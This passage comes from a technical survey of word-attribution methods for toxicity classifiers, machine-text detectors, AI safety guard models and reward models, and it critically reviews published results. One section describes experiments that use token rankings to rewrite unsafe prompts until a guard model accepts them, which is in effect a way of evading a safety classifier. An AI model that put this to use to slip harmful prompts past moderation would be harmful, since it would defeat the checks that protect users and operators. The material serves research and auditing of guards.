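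LIME's overlap F1 on the ordinary BERT classifier was 0.118, far below its token F1 of 0.468. This is probably because people mark phrases, while the five highest-scored tokens are often scattered through the post.

These are old classifiers, but researchers still use the dataset to evaluate explanations, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

### Why agreement is weak evidence

An attribution can agree with people without describing the classifier. A program that highlighted every slur on a fixed list would probably do well on HateXplain, because Mathew and colleagues used such lists to find the posts, and just three slurs appear in 30% of the hateful ones. The program's highlights would be the same for any classifier, because it would never query one.

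Knowing that the classifier is accurate helps only a little. An accurate classifier must use something that correlates with hate speech, and slurs are an obvious candidate. But it may also rely on the name of the group under attack, or on spelling typical of Gab, and still get most test posts right.

Low agreement with human annotators can have several causes. The attribution method may have failed, or it may have correctly found that the classifier uses words people would not mark. The annotators may also have stopped after finding enough evidence, or the label may be wrong. A developer who discards a method because it highlights "gay" in a harmless joke could be discarding a method that correctly identified a fault in the classifier.

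Deleting the disputed words and running the classifier again can often show whether it relied on them. Agreement scores can't replace this check, but it is reasonable to start with the messages where people and the attribution disagree.

### Different winners on one hate-speech classifier

A newer comparison applies different attribution methods to the same classifier. For the Barcelona master's thesis *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) trained BERT to separate hateful from normal posts in HateXplain. The model classified 90.3% of the test posts correctly.

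The thesis compared SHAP's partition explainer with Integrated Gradients and with Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), a gradient method that scores phrases as well as words. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness area | Sufficiency area |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| IDG | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

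IDG agreed best with the human annotators but came last on both faithfulness measures. Ballestero Ribó concludes that it better captures what people consider relevant, while the other two methods better reflect what the model depends on. The comparison covers only hateful posts that the classifier classified correctly, and it counts a word as marked if even one annotator highlighted it.

The plausibility result is clearer than the faithfulness result, because the two area measures of faithfulness are biased toward lists that concentrate their weight on a few words. This bias comes from how the measures are computed. They rescale each list so that the absolute values of its scores sum to one, remove or keep every word whose score is at least some threshold, and average the effect over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

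Suppose three words contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the score and nothing else affects it. The correct attributions get a comprehensiveness area of 0.39, but incorrect ones that give all the credit to the first word get 0.50. The incorrect ones also score better on sufficiency, 0.60 to 0.49. SHAP may therefore lead partly because its attributions were more concentrated. A test that used only the rankings would show whether IDG is less faithful.

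### Explanations of machine-text detectors

Most people have some idea of which words make a post hateful but much less idea of what makes a text look machine-written, so their expectations are a poor guide to what a detector of machine-written text relies on. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested explanations of three such detectors. Two were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.92. The third, with an accuracy of 0.74, was a reduced version of DetectGPT, which compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions of that text.

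The study used 305 answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, each 50 to 150 words long. It compared LIME, SHAP's partition explainer and Anchor, a method that produces rules of the form "if these words are present, the detector will usually give this label". LIME showed the ten most influential words and SHAP scored every word. The averages over the three detectors were:

| Test | Random scores | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
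|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Joined texts: top word from the right class | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Accuracy lost after masking ten top tokens (percentage points) | 51.2 | 46.9 | 28.3 | 50.4 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Agreement after a small edit | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |
| New ending scores higher than the old ending | 0.486 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.799 |
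| New ending scores higher than the unchanged beginning | 0.498 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.774 |

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most faithful and stable of the three methods. The results on the joined texts support this, although SHAP's lead there comes from the two RoBERTa detectors. On DetectGPT, SHAP scored 0.635 and LIME 0.631.

The masking test, which covers the decisions that the detectors originally got right, supports it much less. Masking ten random tokens reduced accuracy as much as masking SHAP's top ten. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that missing words may be a clue to whether a person wrote the text. If so, masking changes the verdict whichever words are masked, and the test reveals little about any method. Masking should instead raise accuracy on the detectors' mistakes, but again neither LIME nor SHAP beat random scores. Anchor corrected every mistake,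 but there were only 105 of them.

SHAP's high agreement between runs is also less impressive than it looks, because the partition explainer does not sample at random and so gives identical results whenever the detector's outputs are identical.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence for SHAP. The researchers cut off the end of a document and had a language model write a new one, until the detector's prediction changed. Since the beginning stayed the same, the new ending must have caused the change, and an attribution for the new prediction should give that ending high scores. SHAP did this in nearly 80% of cases. This is close to a faithfulness test with a known answer, though Schoenegger and colleagues count it as a test of stability.

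### What users liked and what helped them

The same study also tested whether explanations help people predict a detector's decisions. It recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, and each saw one method applied to one detector. They first looked at the detector's verdicts on a set of documents, then predicted its verdicts on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the second set again. Both times, the study asked them to predict the detector's verdicts, not to judge who wrote the documents.

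| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations | "I understand why" | "I understand how the detector works" | "This will help me predict" |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The last three columns are average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Users rated LIME highest on all three statements, including the one about prediction, but then got 21 fewer predictions right than before, out of 216 per method. Users who saw SHAP got five more right and those who saw Anchor got one more, but neither gain was statistically significant.

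Users may have learned the wrong cues from LIME's explanations, which would fit LIME's poor result on the joined texts. The explanations were also much shorter than SHAP's, which may be why users liked them. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate these causes.

The drop for LIME was significant overall (p = 0.006), but that calculation treats each answer as independent although each person gave 18. The drop appeared for each detector but was not significant for any of them individually. No group repeated the task without explanations, so practice or fatigue may have affected all three results. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users but see value in them for developers exploring a model.

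*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) also found little benefit from word highlights. Participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident. With a BERT classifier, they did no better after seeing highlights from popular attribution methods than after seeing none, but they did better after seeing word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. Those weights describe the classifier's general behavior, which is probably more useful for predicting its output on new texts than scores for one earlier text.

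Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked people to predict whether most readers would find a post toxic, with advice from an unreliable classifier. Highlights explaining the classifier's predictions did not help them notice its mistakes but made the task less demanding.

### Fluent explanations

Written explanations may be even harder for readers to judge. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a thesis by Aziz (2026), eight people rated 100 hate-speech classifications under four conditions: BERT's label alone, an explanation from a GPT model, a GPT explanation that took BERT's label into account, or one that also used SHAP scores.

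Readers trusted all three kinds of GPT explanation more than the label alone. Their trust was almost as high when the classification was wrong (96% to 98% of its level when the classification was right). The correlation between their faithfulness ratings and the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness was below 0.03. Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 on a five-point scale but did not help readers tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

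Aziz concludes that people can't reliably distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But the study measured faithfulness against the human rationales in HateXplain, so it measured agreement with annotators, not what BERT relied on. If BERT flagged a post because of an identity term that no annotator had marked, an explanation that showed this would count as unfaithful. The finding about trust doesn't have this problem because it needs only the correct labels, but it is preliminary because there were only eight participants.

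### The case for plausibility

The most faithful explanation that perturbation can provide for a six-word message is the full table of the classifier's scores for all 64 coalitions (subsets of the words). The table gives the exact effect of every possible deletion, but no moderator would read it. Moderators need an explanation they can understand within seconds, and a list that matches how they read a post is easier to use.

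Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, measured how much explanations help moderators. They asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlighted phrases tagged by their role, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison". The tagged phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time, with no significant change in accuracy. The policy rule saved no time. Most moderators (84%) preferred the tagged phrases, although only 36% were significantly faster with them and 12% were slower.

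People wrote these explanations because the best available model for producing them was too inaccurate, and the researchers deliberately made 10% of them wrong. The highlights showed why a post broke the rules, not why a classifier had flagged it, so the explanations were not attributions. Word scores alone might not save any time, because they lack the tags.

Accuracy can also improve when the explanation adds something a quick reader would miss. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people written explanations of the prejudice a post implies. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, expert-written explanations improved performance by 7.2%, compared with 2.4% for machine-written ones.

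There are good reasons to make explanations plausible, but changing which words get the highest scores can hide the classifier's faults. Clearer presentation avoids this risk. A tool can group neighbouring words into phrases, show fewer of them and show how the score changes without them. If the decisive word looks absurd, as "gay" does in the message about the comedian, the tool can show that deleting it lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.23. The reviewer then has a reason to believe the fault is in the classifier, not the explanation.

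## Attributions for classifiers that moderate AI prompts and outputs

Most of the evidence so far concerns classifiers that take a single review, comment or post as input. A guard model often takes several texts, such as a policy, a prompt and a response, and it may generate its verdict as text. Occlusion and Shapley values still apply, but users must first choose which score to explain and which words the method may remove.

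### The score to explain

For a small encoder classifier, such as one built on BERT, the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits can be used directly as the value function, and each word of the message can be a unit.

A guard built on a language model gives the same kind of score if its first output token is the verdict. The difference between the logits of the two candidate words is the log-odds of "unsafe":

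$$s = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{1 - p_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the probability computed from those two words alone. Log-odds of 0 mean that both verdicts are equally likely, and log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.88. Thresholds convert the same way, so the Bangla prompt guard's threshold of 0.43 becomes −0.28.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues found in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) that guards are often very confident, sometimes even when they are wrong. High confidence flattens differences on the probability scale, and log-odds avoid this.

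The formula ignores every word in the vocabulary except "safe" and "unsafe". After a deletion, the guard model may assign most of the probability to other words, and the log-odds then compare two unlikely ones. Software can detect this by checking that "safe" and "unsafe" together still have most of the probability. If a model has a third label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", the user also has to decide whether to count it as unsafe.

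### Policy, prompt and response in one input

A language-model guard usually receives fixed instructions, a policy that lists what is forbidden, the user's prompt and sometimes the AI system's response. Whoever computes an attribution has to specify which of these texts the method may remove words from. The other texts stay intact in every coalition, including the empty one, and get no score.

The instructions should normally stay, because without them the guard may no longer perform its task. Removing parts of the policy changes the rules instead of the content, which can be useful for showing which rule the guard applied. Whole rules make better units than single words, since deleting "not" from a rule reverses it. If removing the rule on medical advice lowers the log-odds from 2 to −1, the verdict depended on that rule. If no single removal has any effect, two rules may cover the same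 content, or the verdict may depend on the guard's training and not on the policy. Removing all the rules at once would help to distinguish these two cases.

The choice between prompt and response matters more, because a response can be harmful only in relation to its prompt. "Yes, that is fine" is harmless after "Can I wear brown shoes?" but dangerous after "Can my newborn have honey?", since honey can give infants botulism. Suppose that two guards both flag the exchange about honey. Guard A reads the question and answer together, while guard B ignores the answer and flags any question about feeding newborns. Their log-odds are:

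| Text that remains | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Neither | −4 | −4 |
| Prompt only | −4 | 2 |
| Response only | −4 | −4 |
| Prompt and response | 2 | 2 |

With the prompt and the response as one unit each, the Shapley values depend on what the method may remove:

| Removable text | Guard A, prompt | Guard A, response | Guard B, prompt | Guard B, response |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
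| Prompt and response | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Response only | – | 6 | – | 0 |
| Prompt only | 6 | – | 6 | – |

If only text in the prompt can be removed, the two guards get identical attributions, which don't show that guard B's output doesn't depend on the response. Text in the response should therefore be removable whenever a guard is meant to classify the response. Keeping the prompt fixed suits a reviewer who wants to know what was wrong with the response, given the prompt. A developer looking for faults like guard B's would learn more from making both removable.

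When the prompt is fixed, the response's attribution values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with an empty response. The score with an empty response can be hard to interpret, because a guard that moderates both prompts and responses may score the prompt instead when there is no response. Using a neutral response such as "Okay" avoids this problem but adds content of its own.

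Refusals raise the same difficulty as "I would never hurt you". In "I will not help with that", the word with the largest effect may be "not", which can puzzle someone reviewing a harmless response.

### Guards that reason before they answer

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The verdict then depends on the reasoning $r$ as well as on the input $x$, and the guard may reason differently each time:

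$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every text the guard could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Two shortcuts are to keep the guard's original reasoning or to have it write new reasoning for each perturbed prompt, and they can give very different attributions. Suppose a guard writes "The user wants to kill, which is violent" and flags "How do I kill this process?" with log-odds of 5. If the experimenter deletes "kill" from the prompt but keeps the original reasoning, the log-odds fall only to 4.6, because the reasoning still mentions killing. If the guard writes new reasoning for the shortened prompt, that reasoning identifies nothing violent and the log-odds fall to −3. The occlusion value of "kill" is therefore 0.4 with the original reasoning and 8 with the new reasoning.

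A reviewer normally wants to know the word's whole effect, including its effect on the reasoning. Measuring that takes repeated runs, as it does for any classifier with random outputs. With 50 runs per text, occlusion for a 20-word prompt requires generating the reasoning 1,050 times. Averaging the probabilities is better than converting the share of "unsafe" verdicts into log-odds, which are infinite if all 50 verdicts agree.

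Switching off the guard's reasoning gives a single fixed score and takes much less compute, but the resulting attribution explains a version of the guard that the operator does not use.

### Comparisons on toxicity classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients on Civil Comments, a collection of public comments from about 50 news sites. Dhara and Sheth trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 comments and examined selected correct and incorrect decisions. SHAP placed most of the weight on a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread it over more of the comment. They conclude that Integrated Gradients captures more context but is harder for people to read.

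This is weak evidence about either method. The paper prints SHAP scores for two comments that the classifier flagged and Integrated Gradients scores for a different comment that it did not flag, so the contrast may come from the comments rather than the methods. Spreading the weight over more words is also not evidence of accuracy, because if a classifier reacts to one word, an accurate attribution should put the weight on that word.

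For some false alarms, SHAP attributed most of the prediction to a single swear word or political term. Dhara and Sheth count this as a weakness of SHAP, but it may be a correct account of the classifier's mistake. Deleting the word would show whether the classifier had relied on it. They report no such test, and they acknowledge the lack of quantitative faithfulness measures as a limitation.

Firmawan and Darnoto ran an erasure test in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (2026). They trained four transformers to separate hate speech from other tweets, masked the one, three or five tokens ranked highest by SHAP or by attention, and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. Masking SHAP's top tokens changed confidence more than masking attention's for every model. With five tokens masked, the average change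 for DeBERTa, the most accurate of the four, was 39.8% for SHAP and 25.1% for attention.

This result deserves little weight for several reasons. The test has no random-token control, and SHAP has an advantage because it also works by masking tokens. Only 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech, so a random sample of 200 would contain about a dozen, and the scores mostly describe decisions that a tweet was not hateful. The classification figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives DeBERTa an accuracy of 91.3% and a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 89.8%, but with so little hate speech, that accuracy limits macro F1 to about 76%. The accuracy is also lower than the roughly 94% that a program would get by never flagging anything.

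### Training a classifier to highlight

Developers can train a classifier to produce good highlights instead of explaining it after training. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chinese, where most models process text one character at a time. Single characters are often ambiguous, so ordinary attributions tend to scatter over fragments of phrases.

Their method first trains a classifier in the usual way and extracts the passages with the largest gradients. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then corrects the boundaries of these passages. Training continues with a penalty that makes the classifier's gradients agree with the corrected passages. If $g_i$ is the size of the gradient for token $i$, $A$ the set of marked tokens and $B$ the set of all others, one part of the penalty is

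$$\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} \max(0,\; g_j - g_i + 1)$$

This is zero when every marked token's gradient exceeds every unmarked token's by at least 1. Another part of the training contrasts written arguments that a text is toxic with arguments that it is harmless.

The researchers compared the highlights with annotated toxic passages in 2,533 texts:

| Method | F1 by character | Overlap F1 | Time |
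|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LIME | 47.9 | 38.5 | 27 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.9 | 59.1 | about 1.2 hours |
| RoBERTa trained with ToxiTrace | 77.6 | 77.9 | 2 minutes |

Part of the gap comes from how the methods turn scores into highlights. For an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, highlighting unbroken passages of high gradient instead of the top 15% of tokens raised character-level F1 from 43.0 to 55.2, with the same classifier and gradients. LIME's scores were not converted into passages this way.

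The table measures plausibility, but Li and colleagues also tested faithfulness. Masking the extracted passages lowered the predicted probability of toxicity more for the ToxiTrace classifier than for the ordinary one. The larger drop alone does not show that the highlights are more faithful, because these are two different classifiers. The comparison with random masking is better evidence. Masking the same number of random tokens in the ToxiTrace classifier's input slightly raised its average confidence, from 0.887 to 0.902. But random tokens are scattered, so masking random unbroken passages would have been a fairer control. The test did not include LIME, so it can't show whether the trained highlights are more faithful than perturbation-based ones.

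### SHAP and LIME on prompt guards

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, present LEG, a guard for prompts that also marks the words behind its classification. LEG is an encoder with 22 to 304 million parameters. One output classifies the prompt and the other labels each word as safe or unsafe, and both use the same internal representation of the text.

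GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels, in a procedure meant to filter out unreliable answers:

1. Ask the model why a prompt is safe and which words make it so. Separately, ask why the same prompt is unsafe and which words make it so.
2. Keep the answers only if both reach the correct label, even though one of the questions assumed the wrong one.
3. Use the words that appear in both answers.

This gave word labels for about two thirds of the prompts in AEGIS 2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat, the three datasets in the study. The other prompts trained only the safe-or-unsafe output.

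For comparison, Islam and Surdeanu trained a plain prompt classifier on the same kind of encoder and explained it with SHAP and LIME. LIME used 1,500 incomplete versions of each prompt. Both methods used the cut-off for highlighting that agreed best with the word labels on separate development data. The table gives word-level F1 for the largest models, each trained and tested on the same dataset:

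| Source of the highlights | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| LIME | 31.74 | 33.40 | 17.69 |
| SHAP | 45.94 | 39.88 | 21.47 |
| Separate word classifier | 69.53 | 70.36 | 45.49 |
| LEG | 79.60 | 75.83 | 65.99 |

Islam and Surdeanu take this as a sign that methods such as SHAP are less effective. But the reference labels come from GPT-4o-mini, and LEG was trained on labels made in the same way, so the scores show how well each method reproduces GPT-4o-mini's choices, which is a form of plausibility. The separate word classifier in the third row scores far above SHAP even though it is not attached to any prompt classifier and so has no decision to explain.

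Human labels would be a better standard of plausibility. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset and agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini (kappa between 0.44 and 0.55). Most disagreements were about where a phrase begins and ends. On the expert's labels, the largest LEG scored 66.11, 58.39 and 50.36, but the paper gives no results for SHAP or LIME.

It does test LEG's faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked unsafe words and classifying the prompts again. These are the F1 scores of the largest LEG for unsafe prompts:

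| Words masked | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| None | 87.75 | 87.97 | 79.76 |
| One | 66.11 | 83.91 | 70.94 |
| Two | 50.31 | 80.15 | 63.23 |
| Three | 37.80 | 77.68 | 56.84 |

The marked words clearly matter on AEGIS 2.0. On WildGuardMix, masking three of them lowers the score by only 10 points, so the guard must be able to classify most prompts from the remaining words. The test has no random-word control. Islam and Surdeanu also did not apply it to SHAP or LIME, so LEG's large lead in the earlier table is not evidence that its highlights are more faithful than those of SHAP or LIME.

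The design of LEG doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The prompt output does not use the word labels, so LEG could mark one word and base its verdict on another. False alarms are a particular risk because harmless prompts have no words labelled unsafe in training. If LEG wrongly flags such a prompt, the word output may correctly mark nothing, which leaves the mistake unexplained. The largest LEG trained on AEGIS 2.0 wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set built around alarming words in innocent sentences. The paper does not evaluate the highlights there because XSTest has no word labels.

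A direct comparison would be easy to run by computing SHAP values for LEG's own prompt verdict, then masking equal numbers of words chosen by SHAP, by LEG's word output and at random. Until someone does this, LEG's proven advantage is speed. The 86-million-parameter version takes about 8 milliseconds to produce both the verdict and the highlights. At that speed, LIME's 1,500 queries would take about 12 seconds if run one at a time.

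### Masking words for a guard trained on masks

Lek and colleagues built a guard for which a masked word is normal input. LLaDA-Guard is based on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. Most guards read the text and predict the label. LLaDA-Guard instead takes each label in turn and measures how well it can reconstruct the text under that label:

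$$s(M) = \ln p(x_M \mid x_{\bar{M}}, \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(x_M \mid x_{\bar{M}}, \text{safe})$$

$M$ is the part under judgement, and $x_{\bar{M}}$ is the rest of the conversation, which stays visible. If both labels are equally common, this score is again the log-odds of "unsafe". The guard reconstructs the prompt when judging a prompt, and the response, with the prompt visible, when judging a response. The formula thus separates the judged text from its context, whereas an attribution for an ordinary guard requires choosing this separation as an extra step.

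The paper's leave-one-out method is occlusion on this score. It masks token $i$, computes the score again and records the drop:

$$\Delta_i = s(M) - s^{(-i)}(M)$$

Masks are familiar inputs for the guard, which removes one objection to occlusion, as with classifiers fine-tuned on masked text. But the guard's score is an estimate, because by default it hides a random 15% of the judged tokens, reconstructs them, and repeats this three times for each label. A given token has about a 61% chance of never being hidden. For a short prompt, some of the measured drop may therefore be noise, unless the software uses the same random choices before and after occluding the token.

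To test the rankings, Lek and colleagues used them to turn unsafe prompts into harmless ones. LLaDA-Guard replaced the highest-ranked tokens with text that fitted the "safe" label, and Qwen3Guard judged the result. The process repeated until Qwen3Guard accepted the prompt or the limit on replacements ran out. For the other guards, the ranking came from attention weights. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Qwen3Guard accepted:

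| Source of the ranking | Smallest limit | Largest limit |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| LLaDA-Guard, leave-one-out | 37.6 | 60.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3 | 53.0 |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, attention | 14.1 | 48.1 |

Comparing the top row with the bottom two mixes the effects of the method and the model. The two LLaDA-Guard rows avoid this because they differ only in the ranking method. Leave-one-out did much better with the smallest limit. Its lead with the largest limit is uncertain, because the reported average of 60.7 doesn't match the paper's results for the three separate datasets, which average 57.0 and would reduce the lead from almost 8 points to 4. On one of the datasets, XSTest, both methods succeeded with 99% of the prompts, so those results don't show which method is better.

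The test is also limited evidence of faithfulness. A faithful ranking identifies the words that LLaDA-Guard relies on, but the final verdict came from Qwen3Guard. Success also depended on how well LLaDA-Guard wrote the replacements. The test had no control with randomly chosen tokens and did not compute leave-one-out rankings for the other guards. The result supports leave-one-out over attention for finding words whose replacement makes a prompt acceptable, but it does not show how accurate leave-one-out is for an ordinary guard that was not trained on masks.

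Another experiment in the paper comes close to a Shapley calculation. Lek and colleagues revealed the XSTest prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each step. For ordinary guards, the probability often jumped from near zero to near one when a short fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. Each jump is the contribution of the new words when words are added from left to right. Shapley values average over all orders, so they would also count the fragment's effect on the probability when later words are already present.

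Lek and colleagues interpret the jumps as a sign that ordinary guards react to superficial cues. That is plausible for harmless prompts, but a harmful prompt's decisive word has to appear somewhere, and a jump there is reasonable. Probabilities also exaggerate the contrast, since a steady rise in log-odds from −4 to 4 looks like a sudden jump in the middle on a probability plot.

### Written reasons

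Some guards, such as GuardReasoner and ShieldLM, also explain their verdicts in sentences. Islam and Surdeanu say that work on such guards has not tested whether the explanations are faithful.

Explanations written in sentences can express things that word scores can't. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* that highlighting parts of the input is fundamentally limited when the toxicity is only implied. A remark may rely on a stereotype that it never mentions, so no word in it contains the insult. Occlusion could still show which words the classifier's verdict depends on, but a reader would have to work out the implication herself.

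Mothilal and colleagues tested whether language models are consistent about the reasons they give for their judgments. They asked four models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether texts from five datasets were toxic and why. They then showed each model its reasons and asked whether more reasons were needed. If the model had labeled a text toxic, they also showed it each reason separately and asked whether that reason was enough. If it had labeled the text harmless, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were still enough. This resembles an erasure test that removes reasons instead of words.

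The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, confirmed its full list of reasons for more than 90% of the texts. The smaller models were much less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B labeled its reasons sufficient for about half of the texts, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. On a 0-to-1 measure of whether a single reason is enough, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.34 and 0.38, and no other model scored above 0.15.

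Some of these low scores may reflect the standard more than the models. Mothilal and colleagues assume that each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient alone. But two features can make a text toxic only in combination, just as the invented classifier flags "you" only next to an insult. A model that gives both features as reasons would be right to classify neither as sufficient alone.

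A guard model's written reasons can be consistent without being faithful. The model could produce the same sensible reasons every time and still base its verdict on an identity term that doesn't appear in them. Deletion can test some written reasons. If the stated reason for blocking a prompt is the word "kill", one can remove the word and see whether the verdict changes. This doesn't work when the reason is something the text only implies, because there is no specific word to delete.

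### Evidence on responses

All of these tests of highlights used prompts or comments. LEG classifies only prompts. LLaDA-Guard can also judge responses, but Lek and colleagues tested their leave-one-out rankings only on prompts.

Their paper does measure how much response guards rely on the prompt. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses, attached each one to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe prompt, and asked the guards to judge the response:

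| Guard | Rise in average probability of "unsafe" | Rise in share flagged (percentage points) |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.386 | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 0.292 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.122 | 14.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.099 | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.019 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.008 | 0.0 |

Lek and colleagues say the last two guards have low figures because they use separate instructions for prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard's result resembles guard B's fault but is milder. It is a fault only if the responses are harmless after both prompts. If a response were as short as "Yes, that is fine", a guard would be right to change its verdict when the prompt changed.

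An attribution that covers only the response would miss this influence because the prompt would stay fixed in every coalition. A moderator might see "recipe" or "mix" highlighted in a harmless answer when the prompt caused the classifier's decision.

Long responses are also slow to attribute. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 takes about 59 milliseconds per input, according to Islam and Surdeanu. At that speed, with queries run one at a time, occlusion takes about 18 seconds for a 300-token response, and SHAP's partition explainer takes almost an hour and a half because it makes roughly 90,000 queries. Scoring the response sentence by sentence first would reduce the time for occlusion to about a second.

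When a guard scores a response as it is being generated, the natural choice is to explain the score that stopped the response. Only the text up to that point can have affected that score, so later words need no attribution. Under a rule like Lenin and colleagues', where two scores in a row can also stop the response, an explanation has to cover both scores.

The paired prompts could also test attributions on responses. If a guard passes a response after the safe prompt but flags the same response after the unsafe one, the change of prompt must have caused the new verdict, so an attribution over the whole conversation should give the prompt a high score. Schoenegger and colleagues used the same logic when they replaced the ending of a document. The test needs only queries, so an outside auditor could run it on a commercial guard. It would show whether an attribution credits the right part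 of the conversation. Pairs of prompts that differ in a single word would also show whether it credits the right word within the prompt.

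## Attributions for reward models

A reward model's score has no threshold and no fixed range, unlike a guard model's probability of "unsafe". A score of 3.1 therefore means little without the same model's scores for other responses to the same prompt.

### One score, or the difference between two

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The scores $r$ for responses A and B to a prompt $x$ predict which one people will choose:

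$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, A) - r(x, B))}}$$

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. An attribution for a single response therefore needs a baseline, normally the score of an empty response.

In this invented example, the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Great question! Boil it for eight minutes." Response B is the same without "Great question!". The reward model gives A 3.1, B 2.3, "Great question!" alone −1.0 and an empty response −1.5. With sentences as units, the Shapley values are:

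| Sentence | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead over B |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| "Great question!" | 0.65 | – | 0.65 |
| "Boil it for eight minutes." | 3.95 | 3.80 | 0.15 |
| Total | 4.60 | 3.80 | 0.80 |

The answer contributes most to A's score, but most of A's lead comes from the flattery. By additivity, each value in the last column is the value for A minus the value for B. The score of the empty response cancels out, so the column adds up to A's lead of 0.80.

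The answer is identical in both responses, but it still receives 0.15 of A's lead, which is half of its 0.30 interaction with "Great question!". Deleting "Great question!" from A produces B, so the phrase's occlusion value in A is the full 0.80 lead.

The same subtraction works for words in the prompt if they can also be removed, but not for the predicted probability of choosing A, which is 0.69 here.

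Another approach is to look for changes that reverse the reward model's preference between two responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alters each response in turn and compares it with the other, unaltered response, which requires no baseline. An alteration is a counterfactual if it flips the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't.

### SCAR

When developers train a language model with a reward model, the language model writes a whole response and then gets a single score. It has to learn from many such scores which words helped. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values to spread the score over the response:

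1. Divide the response into units. These are tokens if it is very short, phrases from a grammatical parse if it is longer, and sentences if it is longer still.
2. Score coalitions of units with the reward model, filling the gaps with blank spaces and setting the value of the empty coalition to zero.
3. Estimate the Shapley values with Owen values, using the SHAP library.
4. Give the language model each unit's value as a reward at the unit's last token.

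A setting $\alpha$ mixes these rewards with the original one. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the reward at token $t$ is

$$R_t = \alpha\,\phi_t + (1 - \alpha)\,r(x, y)\,[t = T]$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the value of the unit that ends at token $t$, or zero if no unit ends there. The bracket is 1 at the last token, $T$, and 0 elsewhere. The experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0.8 or 1.

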